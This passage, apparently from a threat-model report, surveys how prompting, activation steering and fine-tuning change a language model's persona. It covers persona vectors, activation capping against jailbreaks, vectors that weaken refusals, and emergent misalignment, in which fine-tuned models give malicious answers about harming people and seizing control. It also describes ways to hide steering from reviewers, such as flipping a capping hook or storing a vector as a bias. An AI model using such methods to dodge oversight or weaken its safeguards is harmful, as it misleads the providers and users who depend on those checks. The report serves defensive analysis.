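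The theorem rules out only the first kind of match, but the paper sometimes claims more. One caption reads "steered model behavior is not exhibited by any real prompt". The copying test contradicts this if "behaviour" means the text of a reply, and the table of success rates contradicts it if "behaviour" means no longer refusing. The theorem does establish that successful steering doesn't prove that a prompt with the same effect exists. To find out whether one exists, testers have to try prompts.

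### Prompting and steering as one process

Other researchers regard prompting and steering as two forms of the same thing. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat a model as if it held a degree of belief in a concept, such as "I am speaking as a narcissist". In-context examples add evidence for the concept, while steering changes how probable the concept was before any evidence came in. The two effects add up:

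log-odds of the concept = am + b + γN^(1−α)

Here m is the steering strength, N is the number of examples, and b is the log-odds without steering or examples. The constants a and γ measure how strongly the model responds to steering and to examples, respectively, and α makes each additional example count for less than the one before.

With invented values, a = 2, b = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula gives the number of examples needed to bring the model to even odds:

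| Steering strength m | Examples needed |
|---|---|
| −1 | 64 |
| 0 | 36 |
| 1 | 16 |
| 2 | 4 |

Bigelow and colleagues tested the formula on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with five sets of persona questions, including psychopathy and narcissism. Each question asked the model whether it would say a certain statement, and the researchers recorded the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". They fitted the formula's constants at some steering strengths and predicted the probabilities at others. The predictions correlated with the model's actual probabilities at 0.98. The formula also predicted how many examples it would take to switch the model's answer, with a correlation of 0.97.

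This is strong evidence of a regularity in the outputs, but over a narrow range of behaviour. The answers were only yes or no, and the formula describes averages over many questions. It fails when the steering is too strong, and in some models, such as Phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The formula also can't show whether examples and steering produce the same activations, because Bigelow and colleagues fitted it to the models' answers. Mishra and colleagues accept the formula as a useful abstraction but deny that the internal processes are equivalent. Both positions can be right, because different activations can produce the same answers.

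In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte (2026) take a reply that a model gave under an instruction, run it through the model with and without the instruction, and subtract the activations without it from those with it. The difference is what the instruction added, so a prompt is in this sense a kind of activation steering whose vector changes from token to token. When the instruction was to be sycophantic, the difference was large at sentence boundaries and at points where the reply could have turned more or less flattering, and close to zero at many other tokens.

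A fixed vector pushes equally hard everywhere, so it imitates a prompt badly. In the layer where Heyman and Vandeputte applied one, the activations were further from the prompted ones than if they had not steered at all, although later layers partly corrected this. They then trained a better imitation, which works out a separate strength for each token:

r′ = r + α f(r) v

In this formula, α is the overall strength, and f(r) is a small trained function that takes the activation as input and returns zero or a positive number. In the most faithful version, every layer has its own f and v, and training minimises the distance between the steered activations and those the prompt produces.

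When this version steered Llama-3.2-3B towards sycophancy, the model's activations came close to those produced by a prompt asking for sycophancy. From layer 10 onwards, they were closer than the activations produced by a second prompt that asked for the same trait in different words. If rewording a prompt changes the activations more than replacing it with steering does, the lack of an exact match has little practical importance in that case.

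However, Heyman and Vandeputte started from a prompt and trained the steering to imitate it, so they already had a prompt that produced nearly the same state as the steering. Mishra and colleagues started from a vector and looked for a matching prompt, which is harder and is the case that matters to someone reading about a steering attack. Steering along a single direction in each layer also failed to reproduce the effect of some complex instructions, such as certain rules about a reply's format.

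*One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) gives an exact condition for a prompt and a steering vector to produce the same result in one update to an activation. What the vector adds, after weighting by attention, must equal the difference between the prompt's contribution and the contribution present without the vector. Some vectors could satisfy this at one point in the computation, but the theorem by Mishra and colleagues implies that an ordinary difference-of-means vector almost surely won't reproduce a prompt's states exactly.

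Prompts can also do things that steering does poorly. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B scored slightly higher than prompting it on personality traits (90.8 against 87.9) but much lower on imitating public figures (51.4 against 89.1), probably because a vector cannot easily supply facts about someone's life. So a poor result under steering is not evidence that a model will resist a prompt.

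### Record text vulnerability and internal controllability separately

A threat model should have separate entries for text vulnerability, which is how often someone who controls only text can produce the harm, and internal controllability, which is how often someone with write access to activations can. For the adversarially trained Llama, the entries would be 0.000 and 0.910, based on one text attack and one steering vector. Each entry should name the attack, the set of requests and the scoring method, because a low rate may only mean that the testers did not try hard enough. The text entry applies to users and operators, and the internal entry applies to anyone who can run a hook, which may include users if the host forwards steering fields from their requests.

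Testers have to measure how easily text can manipulate the model as served, with any steering switched on, because steering and prompting can reinforce each other. With the invented values above, steering at strength 1 raises the trait from 0.25% of answers to only 1.8%, which a customer might never notice. But it also cuts the number of examples a user needs to reach even odds of the trait from 36 to 16. An engineer at the host could therefore make a model much easier to manipulate by text while its ordinary conversations still looked normal, and a text test on the developer's unsteered copy would miss the change.

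## Measure how far each method changes the persona

A system prompt and a steering vector can both make an assistant flatter its customers, but a threat model also needs to record how much each one changes the model's behaviour and what it damages. For a fair comparison, a tester applies each method separately to the same model, targets the same trait and asks both versions the same questions. A judge then scores the replies separately for the trait and for coherence, which is whether they still make sense. The tester also runs a capability check, such as a set of maths problems, to see whether the model can still do its job.

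The judge is usually another language model with a written rubric. *Persona Dosing* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4.1-mini to score every reply from 0 to 100, separately for the trait and for coherence. Each score is an average of the numbers the judge might give, weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the judge has a 60% chance of giving 80 and a 40% chance of giving 70, the score is 76.

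Because the effect of a vector depends so heavily on its strength, testers sweep through many strengths. Jin and colleagues reduce a sweep to one figure, the best trait score available before coherence falls below a floor:

P(τ) = the largest s(u) among strengths u with a(u) ≥ τ

Here s(u) is the average trait score at strength u, a(u) is the average coherence, and τ is the minimum coherence allowed, set at 75. Suppose three strengths give trait scores of 30, 70 and 85, with coherence of 90, 80 and 40. The result is 70, because the third strength's coherence is below 75 and its replies hardly make sense.

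A prompt has no strength setting, but a tester can vary its wording. Testing one hasty prompt against a tuned vector is not a fair comparison. The tester should then retest the best prompt and the best vector setting on new questions, because the highest score among many attempts is partly due to luck.

### Persona vectors

Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in July 2025. Their pipeline automates the difference-of-means recipe, starting from a description of a trait. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Steering at the Source*, set out how it works:

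1. Five pairs of system prompts define the trait. One prompt in each pair asks for it and the other suppresses it.
2. The model answers 20 revealing questions under all ten prompts, which gives 200 replies.
3. The pipeline averages the activations over each reply's tokens and takes the difference of means.
4. A coarse search, at every fourth layer, finds where adding the vector works best.

The three main traits are evil, sycophancy and hallucination (making things up). Other researchers have used the same method for humour, optimism and apathy. Chen and colleagues mainly subtracted the vectors to suppress a trait, but also used them to detect persona changes that fine-tuning causes.

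Izawa and colleagues tested adding and suppressing six traits in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, using questions that had played no part in making the vectors. Coherence fell as steering strength rose, and it fell sooner and more steeply when they added a trait than when they suppressed one. For every trait except hallucination, scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, stayed within 0.5% of normal, even at strengths where the model's written replies had become incoherent. A host that checked a steered model only with MMLU could therefore approve one that no longer writes sensibly.

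The damage also depends on where the vector is added. The residual stream carries everything the model is working on, so Izawa and colleagues suspected that steering it amplifies a lot of irrelevant material. They instead steered three attention heads, which move information between token positions. This gave the best balance between trait expression and coherence in 11 of 12 conditions on Qwen and 9 of 12 on Llama. Most of the relevant exceptions were attempts to make Llama behave worse, where steering the residual stream partway through a layer worked better. Someone with write access to activations can often get the same change in persona with fewer of the broken sentences that might reveal the steering.

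Jin and colleagues built vectors with Chen's prompts and swept their strength on three small models. These are the best trait scores they found with coherence at 75 or above:

| Trait | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evil | 4.7 | 3.3 | 21.2 |
| Sycophancy | 63.6 | 89.9 | 86.1 |
| Hallucination | 57.3 | 98.7 | 97.2 |

The same procedure can make Qwen an almost perfect flatterer but fail to make it evil at all, at least while its writing stays coherent. The Llama column may understate the effect of persona vectors, because Jin and colleagues steered layer 20 in every model, whereas Chen and colleagues' search had picked layer 16 for Llama 3.1 8B.

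### The Assistant Axis

A persona vector measures one trait, but Lu and colleagues wanted a direction that shows how far a model is playing its default character. They drew up 275 roles, such as editor, jester and oracle, and wrote five system prompts for each. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B each answered 240 questions under every prompt, which gave 1,200 replies per role. After a judge removed the replies that didn't adopt the role, they averaged the activations of the rest to get that role's vector.

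Lu and colleagues next looked for the direction in which the role vectors differ most. In all three models, it ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators, reviewers and consultants, and the default Assistant was near the consultants' end. They define the Assistant Axis more directly, as the average activation of the default Assistant minus the average of the role vectors.

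Steering away from the Assistant end made the models more likely to adopt the persona described in the system prompt. When told it was a debugger and asked its name, unsteered Qwen replied that it was Qwen, a large language model. The steered version replied that it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. Stronger steering led Llama and Gemma to produce mystical, theatrical prose.

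Lu and colleagues also used the axis to track drift in long conversations that nobody was steering. With other language models simulating the users, they ran 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects. The drift already described occurred in the therapy-like and philosophical conversations, while the models stayed near their default when helping with code and writing. The user's latest message predicted fairly well where the next reply would fall on the axis (R² of 0.53 to 0.77, where 1 is perfect), but only weakly predicted how far that reply would move from the previous one (0.10). So drift seems to depend more on what the user has just said than on any momentum from earlier turns. In one conversation, a prompt had made Qwen act as a broker of inside information, and a run of ordinary how-to questions brought it back to its usual range.

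A low reading on the axis predicts harm only moderately well. It correlated at 0.39 to 0.52 with how often the model answered a harmful request on the next turn. The "angel" and "demon" personas are about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

### Capping activations

To keep a model in character, Lu and colleagues put a lower limit on its position along the axis:

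h′ = h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length one, ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position along the axis, and τ is the limit. Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) and τ = 5. An activation of (1, 3) has position 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 3 = 3, which is 2 below the limit, so the hook adds 2v and gets (2.2, 4.6), whose position is exactly 5. An activation of (5, 5) has position 7, so the hook doesn't change it, whereas ordinary steering would have moved both activations.

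Lu and colleagues set the limit at the 25th percentile of positions in their collection of replies, roughly the default Assistant's average position. Capping one layer did too little, so they capped 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They then tried 1,100 jailbreaks, prompts written to get round safety training by asking the model to adopt a persona likely to comply. Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60%. Scores for instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence did not fall overall, and a few settings slightly improved some of them.

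That is a better trade-off than most steering offers, but Lu and colleagues used the same tests to choose the setting and to measure its effect, so the reported 60% cut is probably a little too high. Before steering, these jailbreaks worked 65% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, so even a 60% cut would leave them working roughly 26% to 35% of the time. The evidence on spontaneous drift is even weaker, because the study replayed only a handful of conversations with capping on. In those, the capped models stopped encouraging delusions and suicidal thoughts. None of the models was a frontier model or used extended reasoning.

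Only someone with write access can apply capping as a defence, and the same person can reverse its effect. Replacing "min" with "max" in the formula makes τ an upper limit, and a low enough limit would stop the model from reaching its normal character. The hook in the serving code would look almost identical after this change.

### Prompts often do as well, with less damage

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark that asks models to work a given concept into their replies, reported that even simple baselines outperformed sparse autoencoders. Heyman and Vandeputte cite it among several studies in which steering struggled to beat prompting. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that the benchmark understated how well sparse autoencoders perform. When their own supervised pipeline chose and labelled the features, sparse autoencoders came close to the benchmark's result for LoRA, the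 usual kind of fine-tuned adapter. Heyman and Vandeputte's token-by-token steering also compared well with prompting, both on *AxBench* and on persona traits. So part of the gap came from badly chosen features and crude vectors, and more careful work can close that part.

A customer of a steering service at its peak would have relied on the automatic tool. In *Mind the Performance Gap*, Sprejer, Stanchi and colleagues (2026) tested Goodfire's Auto Steer against one-line instructions for 14 styles, such as funny, concise or misleading. The models had to reason through 171 MMLU questions in the requested style, and GPT-4o-mini scored the reasoning out of 5.

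| Model | Measure | No instruction | Prompt | Auto Steer | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Behaviour | 2.78 | 2.98 | 3.34 | 3.86 |
| | Coherence | 4.6 | 4.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| | Correct answers | 64.1% | 66.2% | 46.3% | 52.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Behaviour | 3.09 | 3.11 | 3.57 | 3.33 |
| | Coherence | 4.9 | 4.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| | Correct answers | 85.5% | 86.9% | 73.4% | 79.0% |

Sprejer and colleagues conclude that prompting gives the best balance. But on behaviour alone, Auto Steer scored higher on both models, and the prompt changed the larger model's average by only 0.02. The averages also combine very different traits. Answers to academic questions already had a professional tone, which scored 4.9 with no instruction, so neither method could add much. Humour and emotion started near 1 and rose a lot under Auto Steer, but accuracy on the smaller model then fell to about a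 third.

The study also tested only one automatic setting for steering strength. Each model produced 9,576 replies, exactly enough to cover 171 questions in 14 manners under four conditions, so other strengths were not tried. A gentler setting might have preserved more accuracy. MMLU accuracy fell by 20 points here but barely changed for Izawa and colleagues, probably because the models in this study had to write out their reasoning before answering, and any reply without a clearly marked answer counted as wrong. A capability check should therefore make the model write at length.

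### Which traits respond to steering

*Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) and *What Can We Actually Steer?* report the same study. It is the widest comparison of steering and prompting, covering 50 behaviours on Llama 3.1 8B. Steering slightly beat prompting on personality but did badly at imitating public figures. Similarly, it scored 71.3 against 69.4 for prompting on misaligned behaviour such as deception and power-seeking, but only 67.1 against 88.7 on stock characters such as pirates and vegan campaigners. A vector can change a model's disposition, but playing a pirate convincingly also requires the right vocabulary. Formatting results were erratic, as a vector could produce double spacing but often did worse than a prompt at capital letters.

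As steering strength increased, trait scores rose, peaked, and then fell, while coherence fell throughout. Averaged over all trials, coherence was 49.3 under steering and about 88 under prompting, and relevance to the user's question was 44.0 under steering and about 80 under prompting. These averages may understate steering's performance if they include strengths far past the peak, which nobody would choose.

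Bas and Novak found no relation between how far apart the two sets of activations lie and how well the resulting vector works (a correlation of −0.05 across the 50 behaviours). A reviewer therefore can't judge a vector's power by inspecting its numbers, and has to test it on the model. Using more examples did help, because the resulting vectors could be applied at higher strengths before quality collapsed.

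Bas and Novak's score of 71.3 for misaligned behaviour is far higher than the 4.7 that Jin and colleagues found for evil on the same model. Evil is only one kind of misbehaviour, and the two studies used different layers and judges. But Jin and colleagues also discarded every setting with coherence below 75, and Bas and Novak did not. A threat model that includes a trait score without its coherence score could be off by a factor of ten.

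*The Steerable Self* tests steering on ordinary personality in small Llama models, using psychology's "Big Five" traits, such as extraversion. Adding a difference-of-means vector raised the judge's scores by about 25% at the best layer and worked in both directions. Neither steering with a trained classifier's direction nor deleting a direction reliably changed the scores.

### Larger models

Steering vectors and prompting both seem to work better on larger models, and prompting improves more. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered summaries written by 13 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They tested sentiment, toxicity and reading level, but not persona. On the smallest models, vectors gave stronger control than instructions. For Llama 1B, an instruction to be optimistic moved the average sentiment from −0.08 to 0.27, while a vector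 at strength 2 moved it to 0.79. On larger models, the two methods were about equal. Larger models also stayed coherent at vector strengths that made smaller ones incoherent.

As quality fell above strength 2, the models first invented facts to suit the requested mood, such as happy events that the article never mentioned. A reader could easily miss these inventions. At higher strengths, the models began repeating words, which a reader would spot at once.

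Braun and colleagues got the strongest control by combining an instruction with a steering vector. With the instruction, a vector at strength 0.5 shifted the sentiment of Gemma 12B's output by about 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5 to do the same. A vector alone struggled to produce toxic text because the text broke down first. Adding a matching instruction made Llama 3B write toxic summaries that were still readable. A host that steers and an operator who writes prompts could therefore produce a persona together that neither could produce alone. None of these comparisons includes a frontier model, so the trend past 70 billion parameters is a guess.

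### Harmless vectors can weaken refusals

A host might steer a model just to make it a more useful product. In *Steering Externalities*, Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) asked how this affects safety. They made one vector to stop models refusing harmless requests and another to make them answer in JSON, a standard data format. They made both from harmless examples, and both worked as intended on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B. On Gemma, for instance, refusals of harmless requests fell from 18% to 1%, and valid JSON rose from 69% to 81%.

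They then sent the steered models 400 harmful requests, first as written and then through an automated text attack. The attacker could only send text and read replies.

| Model and test | Unsteered | Compliance vector | JSON vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, plain requests | 2% | 38.5% | – |
| Llama-2-7B, plain requests | 0% | – | 11.5% |
| Llama-2-7B, text attack | 77% | 95% | 88.75% |

Predictably, a vector made to reduce refusals also reduces wrong ones, but the drawback was large, and Llama-3-8B had refused only 2% of harmless requests to begin with. The JSON result is more worrying because people wouldn't expect a data format to affect safety. Two other text attacks also succeeded more often against the steered Llama-2, but on only 50 requests, so the smallest increase, from 10% to 14%, represents two replies.

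Xiong and colleagues traced much of the change to the first few words of the reply, where a model normally starts either to refuse or to help. A vector that favours a helpful or structured opening makes refusal less likely, and the rest of the reply follows from that opening. Mixing harmful prompts into the data used to build the compliance vector reduced this effect in an early trial. Xiong and colleagues advise developers to repeat their safety tests on the steered model whenever they change the vector, its layers or its strength.

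Neither vector targeted a persona, and some persona vectors may not cause this damage. Lu and colleagues found that steering towards the Assistant reduced harmful replies. But a cheerful or eager-to-please persona also makes the model more likely to begin its reply helpfully, so a host has reason to test such a vector before relying on it.

### A label holds for one strength

All these measurements assume that increasing a vector's strength gives more of the same trait. *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail. Hewitt trained a single vector that steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. One of those tasks is writing with negative sentiment. He also made two vectors that steer towards separate tasks when used alone, but towards an unrelated third task when added together.

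One objection is that Hewitt deliberately adjusted these vectors until they misbehaved, while a difference-of-means vector comes from real examples of a trait and may behave better. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that nobody has clearly defined a "natural" vector, though he accepts that some directions may be linear. The objection is partly convincing as a claim about how models usually represent concepts, but it is much weaker in a threat model, where somebody may well build a vector to misbehave.

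A host might test a vector file labelled "cheerful" at strength 1 and approve it. If the file were like Hewitt's, a request that raised the strength to 3 could have an entirely different effect without changing the vector. The host should therefore approve each vector only for a specific strength, layer and set of other active vectors, and the server should refuse any other combination.

### Choosing a strength

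Jin and colleagues' results on Qwen3-8B show how to read a dose-response curve. Their method, PersonaDose, replaces the fixed vector with a small network that computes a shift for each activation from a description of the trait. The method's strength setting is called T. Training the network took 1,250 example replies and white-box access to a copy of the model. Suppose a tester wants to know whether somebody could hold the model at a sycophancy score of 60.

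1. The tester divides the 20 test questions into ten for calibration and ten for the final check.
2. On the calibration questions, the tester measures the trait score at several strengths and fits a curve that never falls as strength rises.
3. The tester reads off the lowest strength that reaches 60, interpolating between measured points. If strength 1 gave 40 and strength 1.5 gave 65, the answer would be 1 + 0.5 × (20 ÷ 25) = 1.4. On the real curve it was 1.4864.
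4. The tester runs that strength on the ten new questions, with ten replies to each, and checks trait and coherence again.

| Score requested | Score on new questions |
|---|---|
| 20 | 12.9 |
| 40 | 37.1 |
| 60 | 56.3 |
| 80 | 80.5 |

Coherence was between 88.9 and 92.9 at all four settings, above the floor of 75. The setting for a target of 60 missed by 3.7 points, so the tester can accept it if it also passes a capability check and a safety test. The strength is valid only for that exact version of the network. After Jin and colleagues trained it further, a target of 60 needed a strength of 0.8745, and the old value would probably have overshot.

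A tester should reject a setting that passes on the calibration questions but fails on new ones. For each of the three main traits on Llama, Jin and colleagues picked the strongest setting that kept coherence at 75 or above, but only one of the three settings met that floor on new questions. The usual remedy is to lower the strength enough to leave some margin above the floor. If no strength reaches the target without falling below the floor, the tester should reject the method for that trait. This rules out the plain persona vector for evil on Qwen, which never scored above 3.3.

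An operator who wanted that vector needs no further measurement, but a threat model must also allow for an attacker who can train something better. PersonaDose reached 71.5 for evil on the same model, at the same layer and with the same floor, so the entry for internal controllability should give that higher score.

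## Compare activation steering with fine-tuning

Anyone with a model's weights can change its persona by steering its activations or by fine-tuning it. The table compares both methods with prompting.

| | Prompting | Activation steering | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A chat window, or control of the system prompt | Read access to make the vector, write access to apply it | A fine-tuning service, or the weights |
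| Data | One sentence, or a few examples | Tens or hundreds of contrasting replies | Usually thousands of examples |
| Compute | The cost of a longer prompt | Several GPU-hours, mostly to find a layer and strength | A training run |
| Switching on or off | At the next request | At the next request, once a hook is in place | After training, at the next request if the host keeps both versions loaded |
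| Targeting | One conversation or a whole product | One request, or particular tokens within it | Everyone whom the host sends to the tuned version |
| Persistence | While the text stays in the conversation | While the hook runs | Until someone replaces the weights or adapter |
| Record with the provider | Text in requests and logs | Hook code, plus a vector in a file or request | Training examples, a job record and new weights |

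Making a steering vector takes little data, but finding a good layer and strength takes time. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) gives a figure of about 13 GPU-hours per trait for trying five layers at six strengths.

Prompting can require even fewer resources. In *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026), eight examples of bad financial or sports advice, formatted as earlier turns of the conversation, made about a third of a model's scored answers misaligned. The same advice formatted as documents had almost no effect (1% or less).

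A vector can also work on a later version of the model it came from. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports adding vectors from a base model's checkpoints to Olmo-3-7B-Instruct-SFT, a later fine-tuned version. For one trait, vectors from the second half of pre-training raised the judge's score by 9 to 13 points, while earlier ones had no reliable effect. So a host that updates its model can't assume that an old vector has stopped working.

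### Storing a steering vector as a bias

The last step of a typical layer multiplies a list of numbers h by a weight matrix W, may add a bias b, and adds the result to the residual stream. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Steering Works*, point out that steering this step is the same as changing its bias:

Wh + b + λv = Wh + (b + λv)

The two sides are equal for every h, so someone can save b + λv as the new bias, remove the hook and get the same model behaviour.

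In the pirate example, suppose the layer receives the running vector (0, 1) and its last step, with a bias of zero, produces (1, 2). Adding the two gives the activation (1, 3), and a hook that adds (3, 1) turns it into (4, 4). If the bias is (3, 1) and there is no hook, the last step produces (4, 3), and adding that to (0, 1) also gives (4, 4).

Storing a steering vector as a bias in Llama 3.3 70B takes only 8,192 numbers. Llama models have no bias where the vector would go, so someone has to add one and change the loading software to load it. *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025) includes code for a similar change, which adds a separate trainable vector to the output of each layer in a Qwen model.

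The equivalence holds only under these conditions:

- **The vector and its strength are constant.** A bias can't imitate capping, which depends on the activation. Nor can it imitate the method in *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025), which scales the vector by how strongly each input already shows the concept.
- **The vector applies to every token of every request.** Maczan steered only the tokens that the model generated, whereas a bias would also have altered its reading of the prompt. A bias can't single out one customer either, unless the host runs a separate copy or adapter for that customer.
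- **Nothing rescales the layer's output before it joins the residual stream.** Gemma 2 normalises the output first, so the added numbers would have to go after that step.
- **Rounding makes no difference.** The server may add the same numbers in a different order, which can change the last digits.

Fine-tuning can do more than adding a constant vector to the activations. If training changes a weight matrix W by ΔW, its output for an input h changes by ΔWh, which varies with h. *First-Order Steering* (2026) derives steering vectors from adapters, but a fixed vector can only approximate this varying change. A hook is code, though, so it could calculate ΔWh for each input and reproduce the adapter.

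Xu, Wu and colleagues also compared the methods in practice, applying steering vectors, LoRA adapters and direct weight edits to a single layer in each of two models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They tested psychopathy, power-seeking and ten concepts from *AxBench*. With all three methods, the model's preference for the target rose with strength and then levelled off, while its ability to produce a usable answer was highest near zero strength and then fell. These similar curves suggest that an equally strong change to the weights would cause much of the same damage as strong steering. They don't prove that the methods are equally powerful, and adapters normally change many layers.

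For a persona, steering and fine-tuning differ more in how someone makes the change and what record it leaves than in what the change can do. The main exception is a persona that needs new knowledge, such as an imitation of a public figure, because a constant vector does this badly. An engineer can also move a vector into the weights, where a reviewer who looks only for hooks would miss it, so the reviewer has to check the weights too.

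### Hosted fine-tuning

A fine-tuning service lets a customer change a closed model's persona without seeing its internals. The customer uploads example conversations, the provider trains the model on them, and the customer sends requests to the new version. In the forum thread *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal*, one customer describes using a tuned GPT-4.1 to create characters because prompts and retrieved documents did not give a consistent personality.

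The provider can inspect the examples before training and test the model afterwards. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI models on its Azure cloud, says it automatically tests tuned models for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If a model produces too much of any of these, Microsoft refuses to deploy it and tells the customer which category failed. Once a model is running, Microsoft also filters prompts and replies, using thresholds that customers can configure.

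Those categories describe harmful content, so a shopping assistant trained to flatter customers into spending more could pass every test. Someone could also use a fine-tuning service to misalign a model with examples that are wrong but look harmless, as *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) warns.

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service. According to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model lost access on 7 May 2026. Since 2 July, only customers who have used a tuned model in the past 60 days can start a new job. All new training ends on 6 January 2027. Tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on. It will remove tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1 nano on 23 October 2026. An operator who finds a flaw in a tuned persona after the January cutoff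 will have to correct it with a prompt or change models.

Other providers still offer fine-tuning. *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (davevoutila, 2026), a post on Microsoft's blog, says that current customers can continue to train those two models. Tessl, a software vendor, reports that enterprise customers can fine-tune Gemini through Google's Vertex AI and Claude through Amazon's Bedrock. Tessl's account is second-hand, so a reviewer should check which models and customers each service covers.

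### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning can change far more of a model's persona than the training examples seem to teach. Betley and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, including answers about harming people and taking over the world. They called this emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that training on secure code did not cause it, and that presenting the insecure code as teaching material removed most of the effect. The assistant's implied intent in the examples therefore seems to matter more than the code itself.

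The best-known figure, 20% misaligned answers, comes from eight questions that Betley and colleagues chose after seeing the results. The rate was 6% on 48 questions they had fixed in advance. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) introduced a larger test of 240 unfinished sentences, such as "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would". DeepSeek-V3.1 completed this with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described tracking the person down with a gun after training on insecure code.

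Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, where training on insecure code raised deception by 23 percentage points. They then trained 12 open-weight models on secure and insecure code, running each comparison twice with different random seeds. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-235B were significantly more misaligned after insecure code in both runs. Larger models tended to be affected more (a correlation of 0.67), but this trend came mostly from the models above 200 billion parameters.

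*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) found no clear relationship between model size and misalignment across eight open-weight models and thirteen datasets. The subject of the training data probably explains some of the disagreement between studies. When Schreiber and Goldstein trained on reckless medical advice instead of insecure code, all 12 of their models became misaligned, though that advice is closer to what their test measures. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial advice raised Llama-3.3-70B's misalignment rate from 0 to 40.7%. A smaller model shouldn't be considered safe in a threat model just because training on insecure code didn't change it.

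Most of the models in Schreiber and Goldstein's study learned to write insecure code before they became misaligned. In five of seven affected runs, stopping training early avoided significant misalignment while keeping at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task. OpenAI's service doesn't let customers choose an intermediate version of the model, so for GPT-4o the researchers cut the learning rate to 3% of the default. This removed about three-quarters of the misalignment and kept 97.7% of task performance.

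These precautions help an honest customer avoid an accident, but an attacker has no reason to use them. Early stopping may also hide a change instead of preventing it. Under hostile prompts, the early-stopped version of Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained one.

### Persona features

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI looked for the cause inside GPT-4o. They first showed that the training data didn't have to be code. For each of eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance, they generated 6,000 questions with correct, obviously wrong or subtly wrong answers. Training on wrong answers in any of the subjects caused broad misalignment, and subtle errors caused slightly more of it than obvious ones. After training on bad car advice, GPT-4o suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

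They then compared the original and tuned models using a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features:

1. They ran both models on 44 test prompts and ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had increased their activity.
2. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features to see which ones caused misalignment.
3. They selected the ten strongest and subtracted them from the tuned models to see whether the misalignment fell.

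The strongest feature, which Wang and colleagues named the "toxic persona", responds to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. How much its activity increased also separated every misaligned model they examined from every aligned one. They suggest that training on bad advice strengthens characters learned in pre-training that are likely to give such advice, and that the characters' other traits then affect answers on other subjects.

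This is good evidence that fine-tuning and steering can produce much the same persona. But the case was fairly easy, because the researchers already knew what misbehaviour to look for and the fine-tuning was brief. Other features also contributed, and no single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model.

The feature's activity also rose early, when only 5% of the training examples were bad and the model still scored zero on the ordinary misalignment test. Visible misalignment appeared when 25% of the examples were bad for health advice, and 75% for code. A provider with read access to activations could therefore notice a shift that a test of replies would miss, but a customer of the same service could not.

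Wang and colleagues also reversed the misalignment caused by training on insecure code with fewer than 150 examples of secure code, leaving 0.1% of answers misaligned. Later studies suggest such quick repairs are less dependable. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a few good examples also seemed to realign the model, but differences in reply length explained most of the result. Once the researchers equalised the lengths, further training could move the models back and forth between misaligned and aligned. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), a round of harmless training only reduced the misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8, and steering reduced it less.

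### Predicting a change before training

Researchers can use persona vectors to predict how training on a dataset will change a model before anyone trains on it. *Toward Steering LLM Personality* describes how Chen, Arditi and colleagues did this with eight datasets. The original model answers the prompts in the training data. The researchers record its average activations on its own answers and on the dataset's answers, then subtract the first average from the second. The more closely this difference points along a persona vector, the more training on the data should strengthen that trait.

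Suppose an operator's fine-tuning examples all praise the customer. If the model's own answers average 2 along the sycophancy vector and the operator's answers average 9, the provider can see from the gap, before paying for training, that the examples may make the model more sycophantic. The same method could catch flattery that content filters miss. The provider would need a vector for the trait, so it could still overlook a change nobody had thought to measure.

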